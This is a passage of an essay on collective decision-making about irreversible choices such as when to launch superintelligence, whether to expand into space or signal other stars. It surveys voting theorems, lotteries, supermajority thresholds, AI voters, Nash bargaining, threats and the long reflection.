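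A strict worldwide agreement would solve some of these problems, but it could turn a short pause into a permanent ban, since the work could not continue anywhere else. Bostrom describes how this could happen without anyone intending it. If the people in charge are neither very old nor very sick, they may think waiting a few decades is best for them. When that time is up, a new group will be in charge and may have the same reason to wait.

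One reply to the claim that nobody can set the pace is that the United States and China could eventually agree not to build superintelligence. According to *Toby Ord on Where AGI Timelines Go Wrong*, Ord thinks this could happen because gradual progress would make the danger visible in systems that already exist. Bostrom himself thinks that two closely matched countries might suspend large training runs for a limited time and let inspectors check their biggest AI centers. A leading company could also pause alone until its competitors caught up. This would need no new authority, but he puts present leads at only a few months.

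Other objectors accept that someone could set the pace but think that nobody should. The models give dates ranging from today to centuries from now, so whoever chose one could easily be wrong and would impose the mistake on everybody. This is a strong reason not to follow any of the calculations exactly, but a weaker reason to leave the pace to competition, which lets the party most willing to take risks decide for the rest instead of combining everyone's judgment. Governments also can't avoid influencing the pace. As Bostrom points out, restrictions on chip exports, taxes on data centers and laws against layoffs would probably all slow AI down, even if politicians adopted them for other reasons.

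A pause with a fixed end date would reduce the danger of a permanent ban, but the parties would have to decide what happens on that date. The older party in the example would want the pause to expire automatically, while the younger one would want it to continue until both agreed to end it.

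## Voting on a single irreversible choice

The older and younger parties could vote on their launch date. Some mathematical results about voting rules support a simple majority vote. But a vote that nobody can reverse lacks several things that make losing an ordinary vote bearable.

### Two options

When there are only two options, a simple majority vote has a good claim to be the fairest rule. The mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952 that no other rule meets all of four conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* sets out:

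1. The rule gives a result for every possible combination of votes.
2. It treats all voters equally, so if two people exchange ballots, the result stays the same.
3. It treats both options equally, so if everybody switches sides, the result switches too.
4. Gaining votes never hurts an option, and one extra vote is enough to break a tie.

Any other rule breaks at least one of these conditions. Giving people votes in proportion to their resources breaks the second, because some people then count for more than others. Requiring a two-thirds majority to signal a nearby star breaks the third, because it favors silence. Breaking a condition can be reasonable. Juries, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, presume that a defendant is innocent, which also favors one side. But anyone who proposes such a rule has to explain why some voters, or one of the options, should have an advantage.

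The theorem also does not account for how strongly people feel. A voter who slightly prefers sending a signal counts as much as one who is terrified of sending one.

### Three options

The parties may have more than two options. Suppose they must choose between expanding into space now, expanding later and never expanding, and three equally large groups rank these as follows.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
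|---|---|---|---|
| Settlers | Now | Later | Never |
| Planners | Later | Never | Now |
| Preservers | Never | Now | Later |

The settlers want to go as soon as possible. The planners think a hasty start would be worse than staying home. The preservers want space left wild, but if people must go, they would rather it happened now, while no party is strong enough to take everything.

Two of the three groups prefer settling the universe now to settling it later, two prefer later to never, and two prefer never to now. The majority's preferences therefore form a circle, a possibility the French philosopher Condorcet demonstrated in 1785. If the groups vote on one pair of options and then put the winner against the third, the option left out of the first vote always wins, so whoever sets the order of voting decides whether humanity settles the universe.

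A different voting rule might avoid this problem but would have others. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that when there are at least three options, no rule for turning people's rankings into a group ranking can do all of the following:

- handle every possible set of individual rankings
- always produce a group ranking without circles
- rank one option above another whenever everybody does
- rank any two options using only how people rank those two
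- avoid making one person a dictator

Despite Arrow's theorem, majority votes can't go in circles if the options lie along a line and each voter likes an option less the further it is from his favorite in either direction. Launch dates for superintelligence may be like this. In the earlier example, the three parties' best dates were four months, 12.7 years and 38 years away. If the parties are equally large, 12.7 years beats every other date, because two parties prefer it to anything earlier and two prefer it to anything later. The preservers don't fit this pattern, because they like both extremes better than the middle.

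The pattern also fails if people vote on several things at once, such as when to expand, how to divide the galaxies and how many to leave wild. Richard McKelvey and Norman Schofield proved in the 1970s that in such cases usually no option beats all the others, and a series of majority votes can end at almost any option.

Amartya Sen concluded from Arrow's theorem that rankings contain too little information, and that a group can choose better if it also compares how much each person gains or loses. For example, the parties could choose the launch date that gives them the most years of life in total. But a party that cares about the survival of humanity would object to measuring everything in years of life, and any party could exaggerate what it stood to lose.

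Voters can lie about their rankings too. Suppose the groups vote first between "now" and "later", and then between the winner and "never". If everyone votes honestly, "now" wins the first vote and "never" wins the second, which is the worst result for the settlers. If the settlers pretend to prefer "later" to "now", "later" wins both votes and they get their second choice. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s that if at least three options can win, every ranked voting rule that doesn't use chance either lets one voter decide every outcome or sometimes rewards voters for lying about their preferences. AI advisers that could predict how everyone else would vote might make such lies common.

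None of this applies to a vote between two options, but somebody has to choose which two, and that choice can decide the outcome. Expanding now loses if the alternative is never expanding, but wins if the alternative is expanding later.

### Ten small choices or one great one

A couple who disagree about restaurants and films can let one choose the restaurant and the other the film. *Fair Public Decision Making* (Conitzer, Freeman and Shah, 2016) uses a similar example to show why several decisions are easier to make fairly than one.

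Suppose 100 voters must settle ten equally important yes-or-no issues, and 60 of them disagree with the other 40 on every one. With a separate majority vote on each issue, the 60 win all ten. *Proportional Public Decisions* (Skowron and Górecki, 2022) argues that this is unfair and that a group's influence should match its share of the voters.

One rule they study, the Method of Equal Shares, does this with play money. With ten issues, each voter gets $10. Settling an issue costs $100, which the voters who want that result pay between them. The 60 have $600, enough to buy six issues, and the 40 have $400, enough to buy four. Conitzer and his co-authors study a different rule, which multiplies together the benefits that each voter would get and picks the outcome with the largest product. If the majority wins *k* issues, that product is

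*k*^60 × (10 − *k*)^40,

which is largest when *k* is 6, so the minority again wins four.

With only one issue, each voter gets $1 and the price is still $100. Neither side can afford to decide the issue, so the Method of Equal Shares doesn't settle it and the voters need another way to choose, such as a majority vote. Under the formula in *A Generalised Theory of Proportionality in Collective Decision Making* (2023), if 30% of voters agree with one another about *p* issues, they deserve to decide 0.3*p* of them, rounded down. By the same reasoning, the 40 voters deserve to decide four issues out of ten, one out of three, and none out of one.

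The parties could try treating expansion, signaling and the pace of technology as one package, in which a 40% minority would decide one of the three. But these choices affect one another, so a minority that won a slow pace of technology might delay the probes that the majority had voted to launch. According to *Proportionality for Constrained Public Decisions* (2024), rules can guarantee proportional outcomes on linked issues only in restricted cases. The choices also matter differently to different people. For someone who expects a signal to cause human extinction, winning the vote on how to divide the galaxies would do little to make up for losing the vote on signaling.

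Goldstein and Salib argue that losers accept democratic results because every policy is provisional and they expect to win sometimes. They think the ability to correct mistakes by changing policy will be even more valuable in the far future. This is a good argument for democracy in general, but it gives losers no reason to accept a decision that no later election can change.

### Drawing lots

If there is only one issue, a 40% minority can still get a 40% chance of winning. The simplest method is to draw one ballot at random and adopt the choice marked on it. Nobody gains by lying, because a ballot matters only if it is drawn.

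*Efficient democratic decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus* (Heitzig and Simmons, 2020) describes a lottery designed to encourage compromise. Voters rate each option from 0 to 100. A rating of 13 means the voter will approve of the option if fewer than 13% of voters don't. Someone then draws a ballot at random, and among the options that ballot's voter approves of, the one with the most approval overall wins.

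Suppose 60 voters want to signal a nearby star, 40 want silence, and a proposed compromise is to listen for 200 years before sending anything. If every voter rates the compromise above zero, everyone counts as approving it, and it wins whichever ballot is drawn. Under majority rule, the 60 would have no need to compromise. When a ballot is drawn at random, refusing gives them a 40% chance of losing completely, so they do better to accept if they value the compromise more than 60% as much as getting their way. For the 40, the threshold is 40%.

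Heitzig and Simmons tested their methods on more than 2.5 million simulated decisions. On a scale where each voter's least preferred option scores 0% and their favorite scores 100%, average satisfaction was about 61% with their lottery and 67% with most of the majority rules. Voters who planned their votes strategically did no better than lazy ones, which is somewhat reassuring given Gibbard and Satterthwaite's theorem on strategic voting. The simulations suggest that lotteries lower satisfaction only slightly on average, but they did not model voters who must live with a single result forever.

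The main objection to using a lottery here is that it can be fair in expectation and still produce an unfair outcome, as Conitzer and colleagues note. Heitzig and Simmons themselves say the fairness of their methods comes from averaging over many decisions. They remark that few people would suggest flipping a coin to decide which of two newlyweds will be the household's dictator.

Lotteries also give extreme views a chance. If 2% of voters favored something that would destroy civilization, deciding by one randomly drawn ballot would give them a 2% chance of getting it. Excluding the most dangerous options would solve this, but the parties would first have to agree on which options are too dangerous.

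Repeating the lottery makes the problem worse when only one of the options is irreversible. Suppose 5% of voters want to send a signal and each generation draws a ballot. After 20 generations, the chance that somebody has sent a signal is

1 − 0.95^20 = 64%.

A single draw that binds all later generations would prevent this, but they might see little reason to respect it.

When a middle option exists, choosing it may be better for everyone than a lottery. In the earlier example, a coin flip between the older and younger parties' preferred launch dates would give members of the older party 525 expected years of life and members of the younger party 858. Launching after six years would raise these figures to 569 and 936.

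Still, majority rule would give the 40 no chance, and its result would be just as permanent. A lottery seems defensible if both sides could accept either result and no compromise exists. It may be more useful as a threat, since a majority facing a lottery has a reason to look for a compromise.

### How large a majority?

The parties could also require more than a bare majority. In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argued that requiring more people to agree reduces the harm that other people's decisions may do to a person, but increases the time and effort needed to reach agreement. The best rule minimizes the sum of the two.

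As a made-up example, let *q* be the fraction of voters who must agree. Suppose the expected harm is 100(1 − *q*)² and the effort of reaching agreement is 100*q*². Their sum is smallest when *q* is 50%. If AI cuts the effort to a quarter, the best threshold rises to 80%. An irreversible decision should also do more harm to those it goes against, since they can't undo it later. If that makes the expected harm four times as large, the best threshold rises again, to 94%.

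AI may not reduce the second cost this much. It could shorten meetings and draft contracts quickly, but under a rule that requires nearly everyone's consent, the last few people can still hold out for payment. If talks drag on, members of the older party also die in the meantime, and AI negotiators can't restore what they lose.

A more serious problem with high thresholds is that they protect the default. Suppose any change requires a 75% majority, and 60% of people want to signal a nearby star while 40% are opposed. If transmitting is banned by default, the ban stays. If anyone may transmit by default, the opponents can't stop the signal, and they couldn't impose a ban even with 74% of the vote.

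Buchanan and Tullock's argument for a high threshold works only if the danger comes from what the group decides to do. If the danger comes from what individual parties do when the group decides nothing, requiring more agreement makes people less safe. So it makes sense to require a large majority to permit signals, but not to forbid them.

That suggests making the more reversible option the default. For signaling, that option is silence, and for expansion it is probably waiting, since we would lose so little by delaying a few centuries. The pace of technology is harder because stagnation can also be dangerous, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner showed, so neither default is safe.

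With the right default, a threshold below unanimity avoids most of the errors in Bostrom and his co-authors' model of the unilateralist's curse. In that model, giving each of the twenty parties a veto blocked a beneficial act 97% of the time. If only 15 must agree, and the parties make mistakes independently, the beneficial act goes ahead 92% of the time and a harmful one less than once in a hundred million times.

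A threshold that requires more than two-thirds of the vote for one option to beat another also prevents the circle between now, later and never, in which each option beat the next by two to one. Each voter can support at most two of the circle's three steps, so the majorities for all three cannot exceed two-thirds. But when preferences are as divided as the three groups' were, no option beats any other and the default wins.

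### Are many voters wiser than one?

When the parties want the same thing but don't know how to get it, voting can combine what they know. Under Condorcet's *jury theorem*, if each voter is more likely than not to be right and votes independently, a majority is more likely to be right than any one voter, and becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. If 101 such voters each have a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 98% of the time.

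Majority voting could be useful for factual questions, such as whether a new technology is safe. But the case for it depends heavily on assumptions about the voters. If 101 voters each independently have a 40% chance of being right, the majority has only about a 2% chance of being right.

Shared or similarly trained AI advisers would undermine the voters' independence, as they do in the model of the unilateralist's curse. If all 101 voters follow one adviser that is right 60% of the time, the majority is also right 60% of the time. If they divide about equally among five such advisers that make independent mistakes, the majority is right 68% of the time, the same as if only five people had voted.

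However, AI advisers could be right much more often than people. A single adviser that is right 90% of the time would still do worse than the 101 independent voters, but a majority of five such advisers would be right 99% of the time. Goldstein and Salib accept that voting will add less to accuracy as individual predictions improve. The best way to get accurate answers may then be to consult several good but different advisers rather than have more people vote.

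Even careful voters with separate advisers may share the same evidence. In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List point out that jurors all see the same witnesses and documents. If these are misleading, adding jurors won't help. People voting on signaling would be in the same position. Nobody has met another civilization, so they would all be reasoning from the same few facts about the Earth and an apparently empty sky.

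Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) argue in *Jury Theorems* that the theorem's two assumptions, independence and competence, are in basic tension. We can treat voters as independent only after taking into account everything that influences them all, such as shared evidence or a shared teacher. But if a shared influence is misleading on a particular question, each voter is probably wrong about it, and the assumption of competence fails. When people vote on a single great choice, it doesn't help much that they are usually right about other questions.

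The theorem also assumes that one of the options is objectively correct, as Dietrich and Spiekermann emphasize. There may be a correct answer to whether a listener is hostile, but not to how much risk a conversation with one is worth. We also can't count on better advice to bring people's values together. Forethought suggests that people now agree about goods such as health and wealth partly because these are useful for almost any purpose, and that this agreement may break down once technology lets people pursue their ultimate aims more exactly. People may also choose AI advisers with different training and personalities, which would make the advisers' mistakes more independent but could also make their users' values diverge further.

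### Who gets a vote?

None of these rules specifies who gets to vote. According to a popular principle, everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. This is hard to apply to most decisions, because who is affected depends on which option wins. The great choices avoid part of this problem, because they affect every living person whichever option wins. So the principle supports giving every living person a vote, including those who own very little.

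The choice also affects people who can't vote on it. A signal to a nearby star could affect its inhabitants, and nobody can ask their opinion without sending a signal. All three choices affect future people, who might greatly outnumber everyone alive today. If 8 billion living people each had one vote, and representatives cast one for each of 80 billion future people, the representatives would have 91% of the votes, so whoever appointed them could decide the outcome.

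The representatives also couldn't vote as future people would want, because the choice affects who will exist and what they will value. Trillions of settlers may be glad if humanity expands, but if it stays home they will never exist, and the people who do exist may be glad that space was left untouched. A modest alternative is to give future people no votes but require a large majority for anything they couldn't reverse. This protects their freedom to choose without claiming to know what they want, though like any high threshold, it can block action when waiting is also dangerous.

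AI that can be copied raises the opposite problem: there could be too many voters present. Goldstein and Salib point out that AI systems are cheap to produce compared with people, and that their makers can shape their preferences much more precisely than parents can shape their children's. If each AI had a vote, whoever could afford the most computing power could buy an election.

Goldstein and Salib suggest several remedies. The law could deny the vote to AI systems that merely serve particular people, since their votes would duplicate those of their users. It could limit the combined share of the vote held by AI systems with preferences of their own, or how fast those systems reproduce. It could also require new ones to vary randomly in their political views or to hold basic liberal values. Many of these rules would have to be in a constitution, so that an ordinary majority couldn't repeal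 them.

Even with a limit on their combined vote, AI systems could decide the outcome when people are divided. Suppose AI systems may cast at most 20% of the votes, and people favor silence over sending a signal by 55% to 45%. People's votes then give silence 44% of the total and the signal 36%. If one company has built all the AI voters and they all want to send the signal, the signal wins with 56%. People could outvote a united AI bloc only if more than 62.5% of them agreed. Random variation in the AI voters' views would make such a bloc less likely, provided that the company didn't control the randomness.

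Goldstein and Salib argue that all parties should prefer rules against manufacturing voters if manufacturing them is costly, has an uncertain outcome and could destroy the benefits of democracy for everyone. This argument is persuasive for a society that expects to hold many more elections, but less so when a party needs to win only one vote to get what it wants forever. A cutoff date for registering voters would help only if the parties agreed on it before anyone started manufacturing voters. Like a cutoff for claiming galaxies, it would also leave out everyone who comes later.

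As Goldstein and Salib say, the right remedy depends partly on whether AI systems have wellbeing that matters morally. If they do, excluding them would be an injustice to a group that might eventually outnumber humanity. If they don't, every vote they cast takes influence away from someone who can be harmed. The parties may have to decide who can vote before anyone knows which is true.

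## Bargaining when every party has capable AI

A majority vote gives the losing side nothing, however strongly it objects. If the parties bargain instead, those who want to launch probes or send a signal can compensate those who object with part of their own share of the future. Capable AI should make this easier. Forethought thinks superintelligence could produce contracts that nobody can break, and that each party could have a huge number of AI delegates searching for deals that benefit everyone. Whether a deal benefits a party depends on what would happen without it, so the terms depend on that default.

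### What the default is worth

In 1950, the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for what two bargainers should agree on. The rule is to multiply the two parties' gains over the default for each possible agreement, then choose the agreement with the largest product. Nash proved that this is the only rule that meets four conditions. It never picks an agreement when both parties would prefer another, and it treats parties in identical positions identically. The result doesn't depend on the scale each party uses to measure its gains, and it stays the same if the parties lose options they wouldn't have chosen anyway. The scale condition is useful here because nobody has to decide whether one party's hope is stronger than another's fear.

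Suppose party A wants to launch probes now and party B wants to wait. The launch is worth as much to A as 10 extra galaxies, and it is as bad for B as losing 6. If a launch requires B's consent and A pays *p* galaxies for it, the product of their gains is

(10 − *p*)(*p* − 6),

which is largest when *p* is 8. If anyone may launch, there is no deal to make. B would pay at most 6 galaxies to stop the launch, and A would want at least 10.

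| | Anyone may launch | A launch requires consent |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | None | A gives B 8 galaxies |
| Result for A | +10 | +2 |
| Result for B | −6 | +2 |
| Total | +4 | +4 |

The launch happens under either rule and the total gain is the same, so efficiency gives no reason to prefer one. The rule decides who ends up with 8 galaxies. A will say that flying into empty space takes nothing from anyone, and B will say that nobody may commit everyone else to something irreversible without asking. They can't settle who had the right to begin with by bargaining, because those negotiations would need a default too.

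The default can also change the outcome if one party is poor. Suppose the launch would be as bad for B as losing 14 galaxies, instead of 6. B would be willing to give up 12 to prevent it, but can't if it owns only 5. The launch then goes ahead if the default lets anyone launch, but not if the default requires B's consent.

The outcome also depends on when the parties bargain. Forethought points out that some people have a few wants that are quickly satisfied, and beyond those want as much as possible. Such a party might value its first galaxy at 1,000 and each further one at 1, and bargain over 100 galaxies with a party that values them all equally. If neither gets anything without an agreement, Nash's rule gives the first party one galaxy and the second party 99. If they wait until the first party already has one galaxy, both value the remaining 99 in the same way and divide them equally,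 so the first party ends up with 50.5. Good AI advisers would therefore tell the second party to bargain early and the first to stall.

### When only you know what you want

Nash's rule assumes that the parties know how much each stands to gain or lose. Suppose a launch would gain A 10 galaxies but requires B's consent. A can make one offer, and knows only that B would lose 6 galaxies with 80% probability and 9 otherwise. Offering 9 would always succeed and leave A with a gain of 1. Offering 6, or slightly more, would succeed 80% of the time and give A an average gain of about 3.2. A therefore offers 6, and one time in five B refuses a launch that would have gained A more than B lost.

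If anyone were free to launch, A would always have launched, so the freer rule is more efficient in this case. It is less efficient if the harm to B is 20 with 80% probability and 12 otherwise. A would then demand 20 galaxies in return for not launching. B would refuse whenever the harm was only 12, and A would launch even though the harm exceeded the benefit. *Property Rights and the Efficiency of Bargaining* (Segal and Whinston, 2013) examines how the initial rights affect whether bargaining reaches an efficient outcome.

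Making parties wait for a deal can discourage them from lying about how much they gain from it. Schlag and Zapechelnyuk (2023) derive a bargaining rule that divides the gains as Nash's rule does but makes the parties wait longer when the total gain is smaller. A party that understates its gain to get better terms would also postpone the deal. This might work for space expansion if the parties are impatient enough. It would be a cruel way to choose when to launch superintelligence, since members of the older party would die during the delay.

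### Why agreement gets harder in large groups

Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, consider a yes-or-no decision that requires everybody's agreement. Each party alone knows what a yes is worth to it, and one party's value reveals nothing about another's. Under mild further conditions, the probability that the parties say yes when that would be efficient goes to zero as their number grows. In one of the paper's examples, this happens even though everyone knows from the start that a yes would be efficient.

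A made-up example shows why. Suppose that if a launch goes ahead, half of several thousand parties would each gain 3 galaxies and the rest would each lose 1. Each winner could give a loser 1 galaxy and still be 2 ahead. But a winner that claims to be a loser receives 1 galaxy instead of giving 1, and in such a large group its claim will hardly ever stop the launch. To keep the winners honest, the scheme has to give every party the same transfer, whatever it claims. Since the losers won't agree for less than 1 galaxy, every party would have to receive 1, and no party would be left to supply those galaxies.

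Lehrer and Neeman (2000), in *The Scope of Anonymous Voluntary Bargaining Under Asymmetric Information*, extend the result to parties that know a lot about their neighbors but little about strangers. They assume that the outcome depends only on how many parties report each preference, not on which parties report it. As the group grows, either the outcome moves closer to the status quo or some parties must accept a loss. They give the example of American oil fields. Several companies often drill into the same field, and they would recover more oil by running it as a single unit. Almost everyone agreed on this, but in 1975, more than a century after the first American discovery, as many as 60% of the fields in Oklahoma and 80% of those in Texas were still not fully unified.

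How bad the problem is depends on the cost. *Lexicographic Robustness and the Efficiency of Optimal Mechanisms* (2026) describes the earlier results as depending on the cost per person and on how preferences vary across the group. *Strength in Numbers* (Xi and Xie, 2021) shows that, for a project that harms nobody, the most a voluntary scheme can collect grows with the square root of the number of people. A large group can almost always pay for the project if the cost grows more slowly than that, and almost never if it grows faster.

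A radio message costs about the same to send whether the world has a hundred parties or a million, but the sender would also have to compensate everyone who fears a reply. That compensation grows in proportion to the number of people afraid. Going from 100 parties to 10,000 would multiply it by 100, while the amount a voluntary scheme could collect would rise only about tenfold. Voluntary schemes therefore seem unable to fund the great choices when there are many parties.

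In a large group that requires unanimity, the default therefore usually wins even if the parties can pay one another. A lower threshold would let the group act, but only by imposing losses on some parties. The parties could also form a few large blocs that bargain with one another, though each bloc would first have to find out what its own members want.

### Could AI prove what its user wants?

Mailath and Postlewaite's result would not apply if parties could verify one another's claims. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, study AI agents that can inspect one another and make binding commitments. The paper begins with an example of two countries that are close to war over territory. The first offers a division, but it doesn't know how strong the other's army is and offers too little. The second could let inspectors confirm its strength,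 but the inspectors would also discover the weak point in its defenses, which the first country could then attack. So the second country refuses inspection, and they fight.

AI agents might avoid this if each disclosed its secrets to another only when the other's program was committed to the agreed division and to disclosing its own secrets in return. An agent that departs from the plan learns nothing, and the rest punish it. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such agents can sustain efficient agreements that would otherwise fail because somebody would lie. They present this as an upper limit on cooperation and say that systems at the time could not achieve it.

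However, their proof covers a great many outcomes, some of them unfair. An outcome qualifies as long as each party does at least as well as it could if all the others were trying to punish it, and that may leave a party much worse off than the default. The theorem therefore allows the agents to settle on a launch that compensates B fully or on one that ruins B.

A party's values are also harder to verify than its armies. Inspectors can count missiles, but the best evidence of how much a party fears a signal may be its AI's model of the party. If people receive larger payments for greater fear, they have a reason to choose an AI that sincerely overestimates their fear, or even to make themselves more afraid.

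Some parties may refuse to let anyone check. If A could verify that B would lose exactly 6 galaxies from the launch, and A made the only offer, A would give B 6 and keep the whole gain. B does better if A is unsure. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) finds that a party able to prove its private information can sometimes end up worse off than if it had no proof, perhaps because others become suspicious when it keeps quiet. The parties might have to agree on verification before any of them knows whether it would benefit.

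Another way out is to check each party's report against the others', which can work if people with similar backgrounds usually want similar things. According to Xi and Xie, earlier research shows that this can make efficient agreement possible if the designer knows exactly how everyone's values are related. Lehrer and Neeman doubt that anyone could keep track of what each person in a large group believes about every other. AI could probably keep track of those beliefs, but it would have more trouble learning how values are related from people who know that their answers will affect what they pay.

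### Holding out and staying away

Even if everyone knows everything, the parties may fail to agree because each wants a larger share of the gain. Suppose A needs the consent of ten parties, and the launch would leave each of them worse off by 0.6 galaxies. If nine accept 0.8 each, A has committed 7.2 of the 10 galaxies that the launch is worth to it and would give the last party up to 2.8, so every party wants to be last. A could make all ten contracts identical and valid only if everyone signs, but any of the ten could still refuse, hoping for a better offer.

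Faithful AI could make this worse. A party might irrevocably instruct its AI to accept nothing less than 2 galaxies, so that the others have to give way. If all ten parties do this, they demand 20 galaxies for something worth 10, and nobody gets anything.

Parties can also gain by staying out of the negotiation. Suppose anyone may transmit a signal, three parties each value silence at 7 galaxies, and a fourth will agree not to transmit in exchange for 12. If the three contribute equally, each gives 4 galaxies and comes out 3 ahead. If one stays out, the other two still gain by giving 6 each, and the absent party gets the full benefit of 7 while giving nothing. Each therefore prefers to be the one that stays out, but if two of them do, the third won't give 12 galaxies for silence it values at 7, and the signal is sent.

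Dixit and Olson, in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, argue that truly voluntary bargaining must include this choice of whether to take part. In their model, outcomes range from extremely inefficient to fully efficient, but even very small transaction costs can prevent the efficient one. Paltseva and Ellingsen, in *Confining the Coase Theorem*, find that two parties always reach an efficient contract in their model, but that more than two sometimes can't when participation is voluntary. Goldstein and Salib's prediction that AI will make contracts much cheaper is less reassuring than it looks, because cheaper contracts don't reduce the reward for letting others pay.

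### People who won't sell

Forethought illustrates the power of trade with a millionaire who wants every Roman coin that bears Julius Caesar's portrait. Museums keep some, and a few owners refuse to sell for sentimental reasons, but he can still buy most of them, which is nearly as good as having them all. Someone who needs unanimous consent to send a signal gains nothing by buying the consent of 99% of the parties, because a single party that refuses can block it.

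Some people might refuse A's offer on principle. Someone who thinks that seeding a dead planet with life would condemn billions of animals to suffer could regard an offer of galaxies as a bribe. Others, such as a community content with one planet, might refuse because they have no use for more galaxies, and A has little else to offer. If a party wants untouched wilderness, A can at least offer to leave some of its own galaxies alone.

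Any compensation for a risk of human extinction also has to be paid in advance. Parties that disagree about a risk can often make a bet, in which the optimist promises to compensate the pessimist if things go wrong, but nobody could collect on that promise after extinction.

### Parties who always want more

Very rich parties could satisfy their ordinary wants with a tiny part of their wealth. Forethought expects their spending to shift toward whatever they never get enough of, but doubts that this would usually be the good of others. Somebody might want ever more galaxies for a collection, more shrines to himself, or more blissful copies of himself. Today's billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or roughly 6% of what their wealth would earn at a 5% return.

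Parties like Annie and Bob, who want ever more resources for incompatible purposes, have little to trade if the total is fixed. Goldstein and Salib reply that the total can grow, because the parties could specialize and also invent ways to get more out of what they already own. They add that a weak party can trade with a much more advanced one, as long as each concentrates on what it does comparatively well.

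The possible gains from invention are large. By Ord's figures, two parties that pooled their research on propulsion and made their probes only slightly faster could each end up with 6% more galaxies and offer some of them in exchange for consent. But the extra galaxies help only if neither party minds what the other does with them. If Bob hates each temple to Annie's god as much as he loves a temple to his own, and the two start with equal shares, 6% more for both leaves him no better off. Growth also doesn't help two parties who each want to own the largest work of art in the universe. And the gains would end if the parties ran out of things to invent.

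### Threats

Under a rule that lets anyone launch, a party can demand resources in return for not doing something it never wanted to do. Suppose a launch would make party C lose 1 galaxy and party B lose 14. C would not launch for its own sake, but it has an AI that will certainly carry out a threat to launch if B refuses its demand. The default is now a launch that harms both. Given that default, B gives C 6.5 galaxies under Nash's rule, and C doesn't launch.

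A victim who gives in to a threat loses resources, but refusing can be worse for everyone else if the threat is carried out. Forethought warns that executed threats could destroy most of the future's value even if they used few of its resources, because terrible things may take fewer resources to create than equally important good things. If a galaxy full of suffering is as bad as 100 happy galaxies are good, using 1% of all galaxies to carry out threats would cancel the value of the other 99%. Decent people would also be at a disadvantage because they are probably less willing to make threats. They could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat.

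The simplest defense against threats is never to give in to them. If B irrevocably instructs its AI to ignore threats, and others learn of this in time, they have no reason to threaten B. But if C has already committed itself to carrying out a threat, or doesn't believe that B has committed to ignoring it, C carries it out.

The parties could also exclude threats from the default by defining it as what each party would do if nobody could pay it to act differently. C would stay at home, so B would owe it nothing, but A would launch for its own benefit and could still charge B for holding back. C might try to get around this rule by training its AI to want a launch, or by claiming that C had wanted one all along.

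Some researchers have tried to make threats less harmful when they can't be prevented. Tobias Baumann suggested in 2018 that an AI could have a *surrogate goal*, something harmless that it treats as though it mattered. For example, an AI whose owner cares about animals might be built to care just as much about a worthless glass sphere. If smashing the sphere is easier than mistreating animals, an extortionist will threaten the sphere, and if the owner doesn't pay, only the sphere gets smashed. This works only if the AI gives in to both threats equally readily and the extortionist can see that it does. Otherwise the extortionist will threaten the animals.

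Surrogate goals are related to *safe Pareto improvements*, which *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes as limits on commitments that are guaranteed not to harm any party. Two parties could, for example, agree that their AI systems will negotiate exactly as before but replace any punishment with a harmless stand-in. The party making threats gets what it demands as often as before, so it has little reason to object. The agreement protects the animals, but the victim still hands over as many galaxies.

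A law against threats would protect both. Forethought thinks preventing threats is worth a considerable sacrifice, but it isn't sure that all parties would accept such a law or that the law would last. If the law required everyone's consent, a party good at extortion could demand something in return for giving up its threats.

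## Postponing the choice or delegating it

Parties that can't reach a bargain now may still agree to decide later, when they know more, or to let an AI decide for them. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have promoted the first idea under the name *long reflection*, a period of safety in which humanity works out what it wants before doing anything it can't undo.

### The long reflection

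*The Precipice* (2020), by Ord, divides humanity's future into three stages. In the first, people reduce existential risk to a low level and keep it there. In the second, they reflect on which future would be best, and in the third, they try to achieve it. According to notes quoted in *Reading List Preview* (2022), a blogger's commentary, Ord guesses that centuries of reflection or more would be worthwhile. MacAskill has imagined 10 billion people debating for 10,000 years. By Ord's figures, waiting that long would lose humanity only about one in 500,000 of the reachable galaxies.

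MacAskill would postpone settling other stars and locking in any set of values. Ord wants people to be confident about the broad shape of their goal before each "bold and potentially irreversible action", such as redesigning human biology.

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill imagines a reflection that involves more than philosophy. Societies would try out different ways of living, with fairly free migration between them, because people's moves are some evidence of which society is better. He suggests that international rules might stop any country from becoming too populous, to prevent one culture from conquering the rest. A critical essay, *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, points out that this could spoil the evidence, because people can't show a preference for the most attractive country by moving there if it is full.

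Somebody would have to enforce all this. Ord is wary of a single world state, which could become totalitarian or make bad values permanent. He would prefer only the binding international rules needed to stop people in one or two countries from endangering everyone's future. Ideally, the reflection would settle which future is best. If people still disagreed, Ord would look for the best compromise between their views, and he discusses dividing the galaxies among them. Division would suit people who want different things on different planets, but it wouldn't help two parties who still disagreed, after a thousand years of thought, about whether to signal a nearby star.

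Robin Hanson's *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea* (2021) objects that much irreversible change comes from many small choices that happen to point the same way. For example, cities came to depend on cars without anyone deciding it in a single step, and undoing that now would be enormously expensive. Hanson thinks preventing such change for centuries would take a far more intrusive authority than preventing nuclear war or pandemics. He also worries that people would get used to a static world and come to see it as proper, and that if ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever.

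Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, doubts that people could reach such a safe period without first making momentous, irreversible decisions, perhaps including the creation of a global government. Wei Dai, in *The Long (Self-)Correction* (2026), says that people are bad at philosophy, don't realize how bad they are, and are easy to manipulate, so the reflection itself could go permanently wrong. He thinks humanity will be secure only once it has largely corrected these flaws, but Ord's plan requires security before the reflection begins.

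Ord replied that he sees Wei Dai's idea and his own as parts of the same thing. He pictures the long reflection as a continuation of the messy process by which philosophy, politics, religion and civil society have improved morality over thousands of years, and he is cautious about formalizing it because people might get stuck. This sounds much less like a worldwide seminar, but if the reflection mostly continues what people already do, it is less clear what would stop a party that wanted to launch probes tomorrow.

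### Can people reflect while the economy grows?

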